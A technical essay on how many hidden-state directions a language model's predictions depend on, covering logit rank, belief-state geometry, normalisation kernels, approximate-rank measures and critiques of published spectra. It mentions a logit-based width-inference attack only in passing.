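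If a table has low rank, one can write the row for a new prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text from OLMo-1b. They combined the model's logits on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, without running it on the target prompt during generation. The continuations were coherent, and their distribution was closer to the model's, in KL divergence, than the distributions of its earlier checkpoints were.

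In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same authors define a model's logit rank as d if every such table has rank at most d. They cite an equivalence from their first paper between low logit rank and a simple recurrent model, a time-varying version of the "input-switched affine network". This model holds a state x of d numbers and repeats two steps:

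yₜ is drawn from softmax(Bₜ xₜ₋₁)
xₜ = A xₜ₋₁, where the matrix A depends on yₜ and t.

Softmax is its only nonlinear component. A language model over sequences of a fixed length has this form exactly when, for every t, its table for histories of length t has rank at most d.

Appending a token y to a history only selects columns of the table, because the logits after the history, then y, then a future f are already in the history's row, in the columns for y followed by f. Selecting columns is linear, so if the rows span d dimensions, d numbers identify a row, and one matrix for each token and position updates them. Conversely, in a recurrent model of this form, the logits after every future are linear functions of the same d numbers, so the table's rank is at most d. Unlike the local quotient, this state works for every history of a given length and every future.

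A low logit rank does not make a model easy to learn. Golowich and colleagues note that a rank of 2 is enough to express noisy parities, which researchers widely believe are infeasible to learn from samples. The approximation also improves slowly as the rank increases. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and futures of 1 to 20 tokens, the average absolute error in the logits fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by about 37%, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. Golowich and colleagues' guarantee that an algorithm can learn the model from its logits requires a much faster decline, as they acknowledge. The measurements support describing much of the model's behaviour with relatively few directions, followed by a long tail of weaker ones, but they do not support any particular value of d.

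### One token or a longer future

A summary of the past can be nonlinear, and it can describe the source of the text instead of a particular model. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, calls a summary "predictive sufficient" if the true next-token probabilities are a function of it. The past varies while the process that generates the text stays fixed. Hong shows that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves sufficiency. An invertible nonlinear change also preserves it, because the function may be nonlinear. The same is true of the local quotient.

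With so much freedom, the number of coordinates means little by itself. Hong considers a process with V tokens in which the next token depends only on the current one. This gives V different probability vectors, and Hong writes that one coordinate is enough only if they lie on a line. That is correct if the probabilities must be linear functions of the coordinate, plus a constant. But under Hong's definition one coordinate is always enough, because one can number the tokens from 1 to V and look up the probabilities. A finite dataset can be fitted with bottleneck rank 1 in the same way.

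A summary sufficient for predicting the next token may be insufficient for predicting later ones. Suppose a source produces a random digit, then a comma, then the same digit. After the first digit, the next token is always a comma, so a constant summary is sufficient for predicting it. Predicting the token after the comma requires the digit. Hong notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger condition and does not follow from his theorem about one token. A next-token summary may also be impossible to update. In this example, the constant summary and the comma do not determine which digit comes next. The state of the recurrent model avoids this problem because it determines the logits after every possible continuation.

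### Processes with known belief states

For artificial text sources, researchers can work out in advance what a sufficient summary contains. A hidden Markov model, for example, is always in one of m internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. The belief state of an observer who sees only the tokens is the list of probabilities of the m internal states, given the tokens so far. It contains m − 1 independent numbers, since the probabilities sum to one, and it is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, but different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities.

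*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep this additional information. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 such sources and trained linear probes to recover the belief states. At the best layer, the probes explained 83 to 99% of the variance. Where the belief state contained more than the next-token probabilities, the probes recovered correspondingly more. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the hidden state with the encoding of an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse. The models therefore appear to carry forward information that matters only for later tokens, though the experiment did not measure how many dimensions they use in total.

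If a source has several parts, the number of dimensions depends on whether the summary stores beliefs about each part or about all combinations. For two independent coins, separate beliefs take two numbers, the probability of heads for each coin. A table of the four combinations takes three, since the probabilities sum to 1, but every entry is a product of the separate coins' probabilities. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied a version of the game "telephone" in which N simulated agents pass symbols around a ring. Separate beliefs require 8N numbers and the full table requires 9^N − 1, which for three agents is 24 and 728. Predicted probabilities are linear functions of the full table, but computing them from the separate beliefs involves multiplication.

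They trained small transformers on this source and counted how many principal components explained 95% of the variance in the final-layer states. With three to five agents, this effective rank was within one of the value for separate beliefs. Full tables would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents, 2.5 to 11 times as many. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that models up to 480 wide also tended to represent beliefs separately, though they had ample room for a larger representation. In its main experiment, about 100 components were needed to explain 95% of the variance before training, and early in training that number fell below what separate beliefs require.

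Removing tokens from the source can increase the number of dimensions. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid the actions of one of two interacting agents, the beliefs no longer separated, and an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The effective rank of the trained models rose in all ten comparisons, from 16 to 27 on average. With the actions visible, the process needs only 8 dimensions, so the rank of 16 suggests that the hidden states also vary in ways unrelated to the belief state.

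These effective ranks all measure variance, whereas the rank of b_H measures sensitivity. Ehrlich and colleagues add that a count based on variance cannot detect features that share directions with others. They tested sensitivity separately by replacing the encoded belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. In the main two-agent process, this moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies, though the replacement worked less well in some other processes. The output therefore depends on the directions that encode the belief, but it may also depend on the remaining directions, so the Jacobian could have full rank even where the effective rank is small.

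## What is the exact rank in a transformer?

In a standard transformer, the exact rank is usually the full width d of the hidden state, or d − 1. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and an exact rank of 767. Bell's Theorem 18 takes the rank r as given, so this section derives the ranks from the formulas for a transformer's layers.

### The last layer

Let W be the unembedding matrix, which turns the normalised state into logits. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), Zhang and Sennrich define RMSNorm without a constant under the square root. If ρ is the root mean square of the entries of h, and ĥ is h scaled to length 1, a small change δ to the state changes the normalised vector h/ρ by

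(1/ρ) × (δ − (ĥ·δ) ĥ).

The bracket removes only the part of δ that points along h, so the Jacobian of this step has rank d − 1 and its kernel is the line through h. If none of the gains (the learned weights that multiply the normalised entries) is zero and W has full column rank (d independent columns), the remaining steps lose no more dimensions, so the Jacobian of the logits also has rank d − 1.

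GPT-2's LayerNorm first subtracts the mean from each entry of h, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect, and the kernel gains a second direction, (1, 1, …, 1). With three entries, for example, the states (1, 2, 6), (2, 3, 7) and (2, 4, 12) all produce the same logits. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out that the normalised vectors form a (d − 2)-dimensional sphere before LayerNorm applies its gains. The rank is d − 2 wherever the entries of h are not all equal, or 766 for GPT-2 Small.

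W may not have full column rank in GPT-2 Small. Carlini and colleagues devised an attack that infers a model's width by collecting its logit vectors for many prompts and counting the dimensions they span. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this attack found 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768. The count can fall short because W lacks full column rank or because the final hidden states do not span the whole space. Khilar produced the same kind of shortfall in a toy model by confining the hidden states to a subspace, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the rank of J is unaffected, because J also covers directions in which no prompt moves the state. If W instead had rank 757, the rank of J could not exceed 757.

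### From logits to probabilities

The probabilities can depend on one fewer direction of h than the logits do. This happens when some vector w has the same nonzero dot product with every row of W. Moving h along w then changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) uses a "diversity condition" that rules this out. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the tokens' rows, and part of the condition is that these differences span all d dimensions. A vector w that has the same dot product with every row would be perpendicular to every difference, so it would have to be zero. In GPT-2 Small, a nonzero w would have to satisfy 50,256 equations with 768 unknowns. Trained weights are unlikely to allow this exactly unless someone builds it in.

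Even if w exists, the probabilities usually have the same rank as the logits under the idealised RMSNorm. For example, with a two-dimensional state, gains of 1, and three tokens with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the normalised state (a, b) lies on a circle of radius √2, and the logits are a, a + b and a − b. The probabilities depend only on b. At most points, a small step along the circle changes b to first order, so the probabilities have rank 1, as the logits do. The exceptions are (0, √2) and (0, −√2), where b doesn't change to first order and the probabilities have rank 0.

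Going from logits to probabilities still loses information globally, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have different logits but the same probabilities. Likewise, in d dimensions with equal gains, the local rank for the probabilities falls only at states perpendicular to w.

### The constant under the root

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write RMSNorm with its small constant ε as h/√(m + ε), where m is the mean square of the entries of h. A small change δ perpendicular to h now moves the normalised vector by δ/√(m + ε). For a change along h, the dividing factor grows too and cancels a fraction m/(m + ε) of the movement. What remains is a fraction

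1 − m/(m + ε) = ε/(m + ε)

of the response to a perpendicular change of the same size. This is small but not zero, so the kernel disappears and the rank rises from d − 1 to d.

PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets ε to 0.00001 for LayerNorm by default, according to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024). With that value and m = 10, the response along h is about one millionth of the response across it. The RMSNorm code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) defaults to 0.000001, which lowers the ratio to about one ten-millionth. The KL divergence from a small change grows with the square of the response, so with the larger ε, a change along h causes about a trillionth as much divergence as a change across it, other things being equal.

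Large steps along h also barely change the normalised vector. Doubling every entry of h, which raises m from 10 to 40, lengthens the normalised vector by less than four parts in ten million. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 differ by about 0.008, so a computation in that format would usually round the change away. The exact rank is a property of the mathematical function, and evaluating the function with rounding does not always reproduce it.

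Tests on real outputs also indicate that ε has little effect. Without ε, the normalised vectors form a sphere and W stretches it into an ellipsoid, whose surface has d − 1 dimensions. With ε, the logits lie slightly inside the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss and measured their distance from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. But when they reconstructed the ellipsoid of a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, ε made their estimates of its singular values consistently a little too low. They note that this effect shrinks in larger models.

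In LayerNorm, ε restores only one of the two lost directions. The variance of the entries takes the place of m, and lengthening the centred vector again has a small but nonzero effect. But the model subtracts the mean before it adds ε, so adding the same number to every entry still has no effect. The exact rank of GPT-2 Small at the last layer is therefore 767, if W has full column rank.

The constant also lets the normalised vector move in every direction under RMSNorm. If a vector w had the same dot product with every token's unembedding vector, it would therefore lower the rank of the probabilities by one at every state, not only at exceptional ones.

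### Middle layers

At an earlier layer ℓ, h passes through further attention and feed-forward steps before it reaches the unembedding. The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Each step adds an update f(h) to the state through a residual connection, giving h + f(h). Let D be the Jacobian of the map from h to the final state at the same position. For a horizon of one step, J is the last layer's Jacobian multiplied by D. The rank of J therefore cannot exceed the rank of the last layer's Jacobian, and the two are equal if D is invertible.

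In GPT-2, the direction that changes every entry of h equally is in the kernel at every layer. According to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), modern models normalise the state immediately before each attention and feed-forward step, and GPT-2 also does this. If we add a number c to every entry of h, the next step receives the same normalised vector and computes the same update, so every entry of the new state is also shifted by c. This continues to the last layer, where the final LayerNorm removes c. Later positions are unaffected too, because they depend on this position only through its normalised vectors. The output therefore stays the same however large c is, and the rank of GPT-2 Small is at most 767 at every layer and for every horizon.

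Scaling h, by contrast, can change the output even if ε is zero. Suppose h = (3, 0) and a layer adds the update (0, 1). Doubling h leaves the update the same, but the sum goes from (3, 1) to (6, 1), which points in a different direction, so the next normalisation does not undo the change.

The residual connections make other exact kernels unlikely. The derivative of h + f(h) is I + f′, where I is the identity matrix and f′ is the Jacobian of the update. This derivative removes a direction δ only if f′δ = −δ, meaning the update exactly cancels the change. That is impossible if f′ shortens every vector. If f is a feed-forward network with 32 hidden units, f′ has rank at most 32, so the step can remove at most 32 independent directions. Without the residual connection, the same network would limit the rank to 32.

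We can prove that exact cancellation has probability zero for random weights. If the transformer's components are real-analytic, the determinant of D for any given prompt is a real-analytic function of the weight matrices. If we set the matrices that write each update into the state to zero, every layer copies h, so D = I and the determinant is 1. Since the determinant is not zero everywhere, it can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. There are countably many prompts, and a countable union of zero-volume sets also has zero volume. So if the initial matrices come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one D is invertible for every prompt.

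The same reasoning shows that a random W has full column rank if the vocabulary is at least as large as d. With nonzero gains and ε above zero, the one-step rank at the states that prompts produce is then exactly d under RMSNorm and d − 1 under LayerNorm. Because this is the highest possible rank, it is constant near those states, so the constant-rank theorem applies.

Full or nearly full rank is plausible for trained weights, but this argument doesn't prove it, because training could move the weights into the exceptional set. A proof would have to rule this out, as Nikolaou and colleagues did for their theorem about prompts and states. Still, it is hard to see why training would produce exact cancellation. A layer that shrinks a direction to a billionth of its size has almost exactly the same effect on the predictions as one that removes it, but only removing the direction lowers the exact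 rank.

A designer can give a transformer a large kernel. Bell's split-memory transformer divides the 768 entries of each state into a "trunk" of 128 and a "memory" of 640, and computes the logits from the trunk alone. At the last layer, all 640 memory entries lie in the kernel, and LayerNorm also removes the trunk's mean, so the rank is at most 127. At earlier layers, the memory can influence the trunk through a small learned connection, so individual memory entries need not lie in the kernel. But for a horizon of one step, every influence must pass through the final trunk, so the limit of 127 still holds.

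### Longer horizons

For H steps, J is the Jacobians of the individual steps stacked vertically. A change δ leaves all the logits unchanged to first order only if it does so at every step, so the kernel of J is the intersection of the steps' kernels. Adding a step can shrink this intersection but not enlarge it, so the rank cannot fall as H grows.

Suppose a state has three entries and the output is h₁ at the first step, h₁ + h₂ at the second and h₂ at the third. The first step alone has rank 1. Including the second step raises the rank to 2, because the outputs now also depend on h₂. The third step leaves the rank at 2, since the first two outputs already determine h₂. The entry h₃ stays in the kernel unless a later output depends on it.

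A longer horizon can increase the rank only if we insert h before the last layer. The model uses the last layer's output only to compute the logits at the same position, because attention at later positions uses the inputs to each layer. If we insert h after the last layer, the Jacobians of the second and later steps are therefore zero, and the rank is the same for every H. A state inserted earlier can affect later tokens through attention in the remaining layers.

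This could make a large difference in the split-memory transformer, because the logits at each step pass through a different position's final trunk, and each trunk can carry up to 127 directions. For a state inserted before the last layer, the limit on the rank is 127 for one step and 254 for two, and it exceeds the full width of 768 from seven steps on. Whether the rank actually rises this fast depends on how much of the memory later positions read.

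In an ordinary transformer, later steps can barely increase the exact rank. If GPT-2 Small already has rank 767 after one step, later steps cannot increase it at all, because the mean direction stays in every step's kernel. They can still make the output respond much more strongly to some of the 767 directions without changing the rank.

The exact rank of a standard model therefore depends mostly on its width and its type of normalisation. It is well defined, but it is about the same for a randomly initialised network as one would expect for a trained one. For GPT-2 Small, the local summary given by the constant-rank theorem only reduces 768 numbers to 767. To find out how many directions matter in practice, researchers have to decide how weak a response to ignore and count an approximate rank instead.

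## How is an approximate rank measured, and what have measurements found?

An approximate rank counts the directions to which the output responds strongly, so it depends on how one measures strength and the cutoff one chooses. Researchers usually measure strength by the singular values of J. If we move the state a distance of 1 in every direction, the first-order changes in the output form an ellipsoid, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of its half-axes. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero.

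*Learning to Compress* (2024) studies how networks reduce the dimension of their representations during training. It defines a layer's local rank as the average, over the data, of the rank of the layer's Jacobian with respect to the network's input. But matrices without full rank occupy zero volume in the space of all matrices, so the exact rank is nearly always the maximum. The paper therefore counts only singular values above a threshold ε.

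### Computing the singular values

To measure the spectrum of b_H, a researcher first fixes the layer, the horizon and the forced continuation. Standard machine-learning software can then use automatic differentiation to compute products with J without storing J. Forward mode takes a change δ to the state and returns Jδ, the first-order change in every logit. Reverse mode, which is also used to compute gradients in training, takes one weight per logit and returns the weighted sum of the rows of J.

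For GPT-2 Small and ten steps, J has 768 columns and 502,570 rows. Forward mode computes the whole matrix in 768 passes, one for each entry of h, whereas reverse mode needs one pass for each row. J contains about 386 million numbers, but a program can find its singular values without storing them all. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which is 768 by 768 whatever the horizon. Since JᵀJ is a sum over logits, the program can add the contributions one batch at a time and discard each batch afterwards.

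Squaring the singular values loses precision. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors obscure eigenvalues below roughly a ten-millionth of the largest, which correspond to singular values below about 1/3,000 of the largest. One of these is the very weak response along h that the small constant in RMSNorm creates.

For wide models, one can multiply J by a small number k of random directions. The strong directions dominate these products, so if the singular values fall quickly, a k slightly larger than the number of strong directions is usually enough to find them. Another k reverse passes then approximate the largest singular values. *Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think* (2024) estimates the Jacobian ranks of intermediate layers by combining random projections with automatic differentiation. It reports the smallest number of principal components needed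 to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. An estimate from k random directions can never exceed k, so a result close to k is a reason to repeat the calculation with a larger k.

### From a spectrum to a number

Suppose a Jacobian has the six singular values 9, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0.001. The square of a singular value is often called its energy, and here the energies add up to almost exactly 100. The common ways of counting directions give very different answers:

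| Count | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of singular values above zero | 6 |
| Threshold rank | Number of singular values above a chosen value, here 0.5 | 5 |
| 95% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 95% of the total energy | 2 |
| Participation ratio | Square of the total energy, divided by the sum of the squared energies | 1.47 |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the largest energy | 1.23 |

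If all six singular values were equal and above the threshold, every count would be 6. Dividing the total energy by the number of entries in h gives the average squared response to a change of length 1 in a random direction. A 95% energy rank therefore leaves out directions that together contribute at most 5% of that average.

A long tail of weak directions also affects the counts differently. Adding 1,000 singular values of 0.1 to the example increases the total energy by only 10%. The stable rank rises from 1.23 to 1.36 and the participation ratio from 1.47 to 1.77, but the 95% energy rank rises from 2 to about 455. A few strong directions with a long tail can give the same count as several hundred directions of similar strength, so a useful report gives the whole spectrum along with the threshold.

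All the counts except the exact rank depend on the units of the hidden state. For example, the map (h₁, h₂) → (10h₁, h₂) has singular values 10 and 1. The first direction holds 99% of the energy, so the 95% energy rank is 1. If we replace h₁ with the coordinate a = 10h₁, the same map becomes (a, h₂) → (a, h₂). Both singular values are now 1, so the 95% energy rank is 2. The exact rank is 2 in both coordinate systems. A change of coordinates always preserves the exact rank, but it can change the singular values unless it only rotates or reflects the space.

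For the same reason, applying one map after another can raise the effective rank, but not the exact rank. The maps (h₁, h₂) → (h₁/10, h₂) and (h₁, h₂) → (10h₁, h₂) each have a 95% energy rank of 1, but applying both leaves every state unchanged, so the combined map has a 95% energy rank of 2. Moving the starting point to an earlier layer can therefore raise or lower the effective rank for one-step predictions.

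Using the entries of h without rescaling is a convention. One alternative is to measure each change relative to how much the states of different prompts vary in that direction. A direction in which the states never vary then contributes nothing, even if the output would respond strongly to a change in it. This alternative therefore measures something different from the rank of b_H.

### Measuring the output by its probabilities

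An approximate rank also requires a way to measure distance between outputs. Euclidean distance between logit vectors weights all tokens equally, including the tens of thousands with almost no chance of appearing. KL divergence gives more weight to more likely tokens, and using it leads to a different matrix.

Suppose a change to the state raises the logit of token i by Δᵢ. Softmax then gives token i the new probability pᵢe^Δᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼe^Δⱼ. If we insert this into the definition of KL divergence, it simplifies to

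KL = ln(Σᵢ pᵢe^Δᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢΔᵢ.

Expanding the exponentials and the logarithm to second order leaves half the variance of Δ, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. In matrix form, this variance is Δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To first order, Δ = Jδ, so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF_xδ, with F_x = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

F_x is the Fisher information matrix for prompt x, and the error in the approximation shrinks like the cube of the length of δ. For two equally likely tokens, raising one logit and lowering the other by 0.1 gives logit changes with a variance of 0.01 and a predicted KL divergence of 0.005 nats. The exact value is 0.00499 nats.

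An equal change in all logits has zero variance, so F_x gives it no weight, and the rank of F_x equals the rank of the map from the state to the probabilities. Rare tokens have little effect on F_x. Raising one logit by 0.1 causes a divergence of about 0.00125 nats if the token has a probability of one half, but only about 0.000000005 nats if its probability is one in a million. The spectrum of F_x can therefore differ considerably from that of JᵀJ for the same state. For several steps, the sum of their Fisher matrices gives the second-order formula for the sum of their KL divergences.

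We can also estimate F_x without computing J. The language-modelling loss for next token y is −ln p_y, and its gradient with respect to h is Jᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y is 1 at token y and 0 elsewhere. If we draw tokens from the model's own probabilities, multiply each token's gradient by its transpose, and average the resulting matrices, the average approaches F_x as we draw more tokens. Each gradient takes one reverse pass. But each matrix has rank 1, so n gradients give an estimate of rank at most n, even if the output depends on more than n directions.

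Two of Bell's figures for Mistral-7B allow a rough test of the formula. When independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to every entry of the state, the expected divergence is ½ × 0.1² times the trace of the Fisher matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). Bell's estimated trace of 8.49 gives a prediction of 0.042 nats, but Bell measured a median of 0.119, nearly three times as much. The gap may be partly because the noise is large. Its typical length over 4,096 entries is 6.4, more than the 5.13 that Bell reports as the typical distance between neighbouring states. Error in the estimated trace may also contribute.

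### Averaging over prompts

A local rank is defined at a single state, but researchers often average JᵀJ or F_x over many prompts before computing a spectrum. The average can have a higher rank than any of the matrices averaged.

In the three-variable example, with outputs (s, s², −s) and s = h₁ + h₂², every local rank is 1, but the sensitive direction (1, 2h₂, 0) turns as h₂ changes. Take the states (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). At both, s = 0 and JᵀJ is 2 times the product of the sensitive direction with its transpose. The sensitive direction is (1, 0, 0) at one state and (1, 2, 0) at the other. The average of the two matrices is

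[ 2 2 0 ]
[ 2 4 0 ]
[ 0 0 0 ]

This matrix has rank 2. Its nonzero eigenvalues are about 5.24 and 0.76, which account for 87% and 13% of the energy, so the 95% energy rank is also 2.

In general, a direction lies in the kernel of the average only if it lies in the kernel of J at every state in the sample. The rank of the average is therefore the number of dimensions spanned by the sensitive directions from all the sampled states together. Two other measures avoid this effect. Jacot's Jacobian rank takes the highest local rank, and the local rank in *Learning to Compress* averages the ranks instead of the matrices. Both give 1 in the example.

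The averaged matrix is still the right one for questions about fixed directions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses it to find weights that can change without affecting a network's output on a dataset. If the averaged matrix for a layer has a zero eigenvalue, the output does not respond to the corresponding direction for any input in the dataset, so the weights that feed into that direction can vary freely. If the preceding layer has d outputs, each such direction frees d weights, which appear as d zero eigenvalues in the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This application needs directions that are irrelevant for every input, while the constant-rank theorem allows the irrelevant directions to differ from state to state.

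Averaging over prompts can also make the effective rank too low for a typical prompt. Because energies are squares, a prompt with gradients ten times as long as another's has a hundred times the weight. If a few prompts with very long gradients share a few directions, those directions can hold most of the energy, even if the output depends on many other directions for most prompts.

### Golden's detached Jacobians

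In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computed the singular values of related matrices in open models of up to 70 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each input token has its own matrix, which describes how the token's embedding, the vector the model starts with, contributes to the final vector the model uses to predict the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072.

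These matrices are what Golden calls "detached" Jacobians, which differ from ordinary ones. Golden ran each model normally but, when differentiating, held constant the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and a nonlinear factor in each activation function. The activation function Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(x), where sigmoid is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, shows the difference. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.88 and Swish(x) is 1.76. The detached derivative holds the sigmoid constant at 0.88, so multiplying it by x gives exactly Swish(x). The true derivative includes the change in the sigmoid and equals 1.09. It correctly predicts how Swish(x) changes if x rises slightly, but multiplying it by x gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

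The same holds for a whole model. Golden multiplied each detached matrix by its token's embedding and added the results. The sum matched the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The true Jacobian did not reproduce the output this way. But Golden notes that the detached matrices are valid only for the exact input they were computed for. They give the wrong response to nearby inputs.

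The two kinds of Jacobian can therefore have different kernels, and neither one's rank bounds the other's. For RMSNorm without its small constant, the true Jacobian removes the direction along h, while the detached version only divides by a fixed number and removes nothing. Llama's SwiGLU activation multiplies two quantities computed from the state, and Golden holds one of them constant, so a change to the state that affects only this quantity changes the true output but not the detached one.

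Golden found that the singular values of the detached matrices fell steeply for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", and he calls the spectra "extremely low rank". The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "one". Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

However, a rank-1 matrix is enough to reproduce one output. For any nonzero input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y. Golden's matrices come from the model's weights rather than being constructed to fit an output, so their steep spectra do give some information about how each model combines its input. The spectra do not show how many directions the output responds to, and the matrices map embeddings to a final vector, not a hidden state to logits.

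### Bell's gradient covariances

Bell's spectra do start from a hidden state, usually at the middle layer. For each prompt, taken from Wikipedia text, Bell computed the gradient of the loss for the actual next token. He multiplied each gradient by its transpose and averaged the results over 2,000 prompts for models of up to about 3 billion parameters, and over 200 prompts for models of 7 to 14 billion. He used this average, the gradient covariance, in place of the Fisher matrix in all his measurements. With enough prompts, the two matrices would agree if the next tokens in the texts followed the model's probabilities exactly. Bell does not claim that they agree at these sample sizes.

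In GPT-2 Medium, which has a width of 1,024, the spectrum declines gradually. The top 16 directions hold 15.7% of the energy, the top 128 hold 50.1%, the top 256 hold 69.4% and the top 512 hold 88.8%. If the energy were spread evenly, 128 directions would hold 12.5%, so it is concentrated, but there is no obvious cutoff for the rank. Bell writes that the bottom 512 directions hold less than 0.01% of the energy. This contradicts his table, which implies that they hold 11.2%.

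The largest eigenvalue in GPT-2 Medium is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ times the smallest. The architecture alone would produce such a ratio, because every gradient in GPT-2 is perpendicular to the direction that changes all entries of h equally, so the smallest eigenvalue would be zero in exact arithmetic. The ratio therefore probably reflects rounding error. Bell takes it as a sign that the bottom directions carry negligible gradient, but it gives no information about weak directions other than this one.

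Across models, the spectra that Bell measured with 2,000 prompts differ sharply from those measured with 200. For the five models other than Gemma-2B with 2,000 prompts, the counts in the last column are calculated from the fractions of the width that Bell reports.

| Model | Width | Prompts | Energy in top 128 directions | 95% energy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 2,000 | 55% | 622 |
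| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2,000 | 53% | 691 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 58% | 694 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 67% | 674 |
| Gemma-2B | 2,304 | 2,000 | 63% | 681 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 58% | 717 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 99% | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 99% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 99% | 107 |

Bell attributes the high concentration in the three largest models to newer components, such as RMSNorm, and to training on more text. But TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B also use RMSNorm, and their figures are much closer to GPT-2's than to Mistral-7B's. The concentration jumps from 67% to 99% where the number of prompts drops from 2,000 to 200. The 95% energy rank barely varies among the models measured with 2,000 prompts, although their widths differ by a factor of two, but it falls to about 100 for all three models measured with 200. Computing a small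 model's spectrum from 200 prompts would show how much of this drop comes from the sample size.

Sample size limits the rank of these matrices. The average of 200 rank-1 matrices has rank at most 200, so in Qwen3-14B at least 4,920 of the 5,120 eigenvalues are zero regardless of the model's behaviour. Bell notes that if the 200 gradients were mutually perpendicular and equally long, 128 directions would hold 64% of the energy. Even 2,000 prompts are too few to give full rank in the four models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

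### The split-half test

Bell tested whether the 128 directions in the three largest models are a property of the model or of the sample. He drew 400 new prompts for each model, split them in half, and computed the top 128 directions from one half. He then measured what fraction of the other half's energy these directions hold. A random set of 128 directions would hold 128/d of it on average.

| Model | Energy in the half used to find the directions | Energy in the other half | Expected from random directions |
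|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 99.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The directions from one half therefore do little better on new prompts than random directions. Each half also has its own set of 128 directions that hold about 99% of its energy. Bell concludes that the 99% figure describes the sample and does not identify a stable subspace. Finding such a subspace, according to Bell, requires many more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions.

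Gradients that share almost no directions can produce both results. Suppose the 200 gradients are perpendicular to one another but differ in length. The eigenvalues are then proportional to the squared lengths, and the top 128 directions are those of the 128 longest gradients. A gradient is close to zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability near 1, because p − e_y is then close to zero. If 72 of the 200 prompts have easily predicted next tokens, the gradients of the other 128 could hold 99% of the energy without sharing any direction. The subspace would then capture no more of a new prompt's gradient than a random subspace does. The real subspaces captured about twice as much as random ones, so the gradients do share some directions, but this is weak evidence for a small subspace that matters for all prompts.

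The evidence for a shared subspace is better in GPT-2 Small, where the top 128 of 768 directions hold 56% of the energy. In an appendix, Bell compares the "behavior vector" of each of 99 held-out prompts with the subspace computed from other prompts. The subspace contains 45 to 88% of the vector's squared length, and about 60% on average. A random subspace would contain only 17% if the vector is the loss gradient and the subspace has 128 dimensions, as in Bell's main experiments. In that case, the sensitive directions in GPT-2 Small would overlap substantially from prompt to prompt, though each prompt's vector also has a large component outside the shared subspace.

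### Why these spectra do not give a local rank

Each of Bell's spectra describes how gradients vary from prompt to prompt, not the Jacobian J at a single state. Each prompt contributes one gradient for one next token. This gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so its contribution has rank at most 1, whatever the rank of J. The 681 directions in Gemma-2B could therefore arise whether the output at each state depends on hundreds of directions or on only a few that differ from prompt to prompt. Separating these cases would require computing F_x at individual states, either from J or from many sampled tokens, and then comparing the spectra of different prompts.

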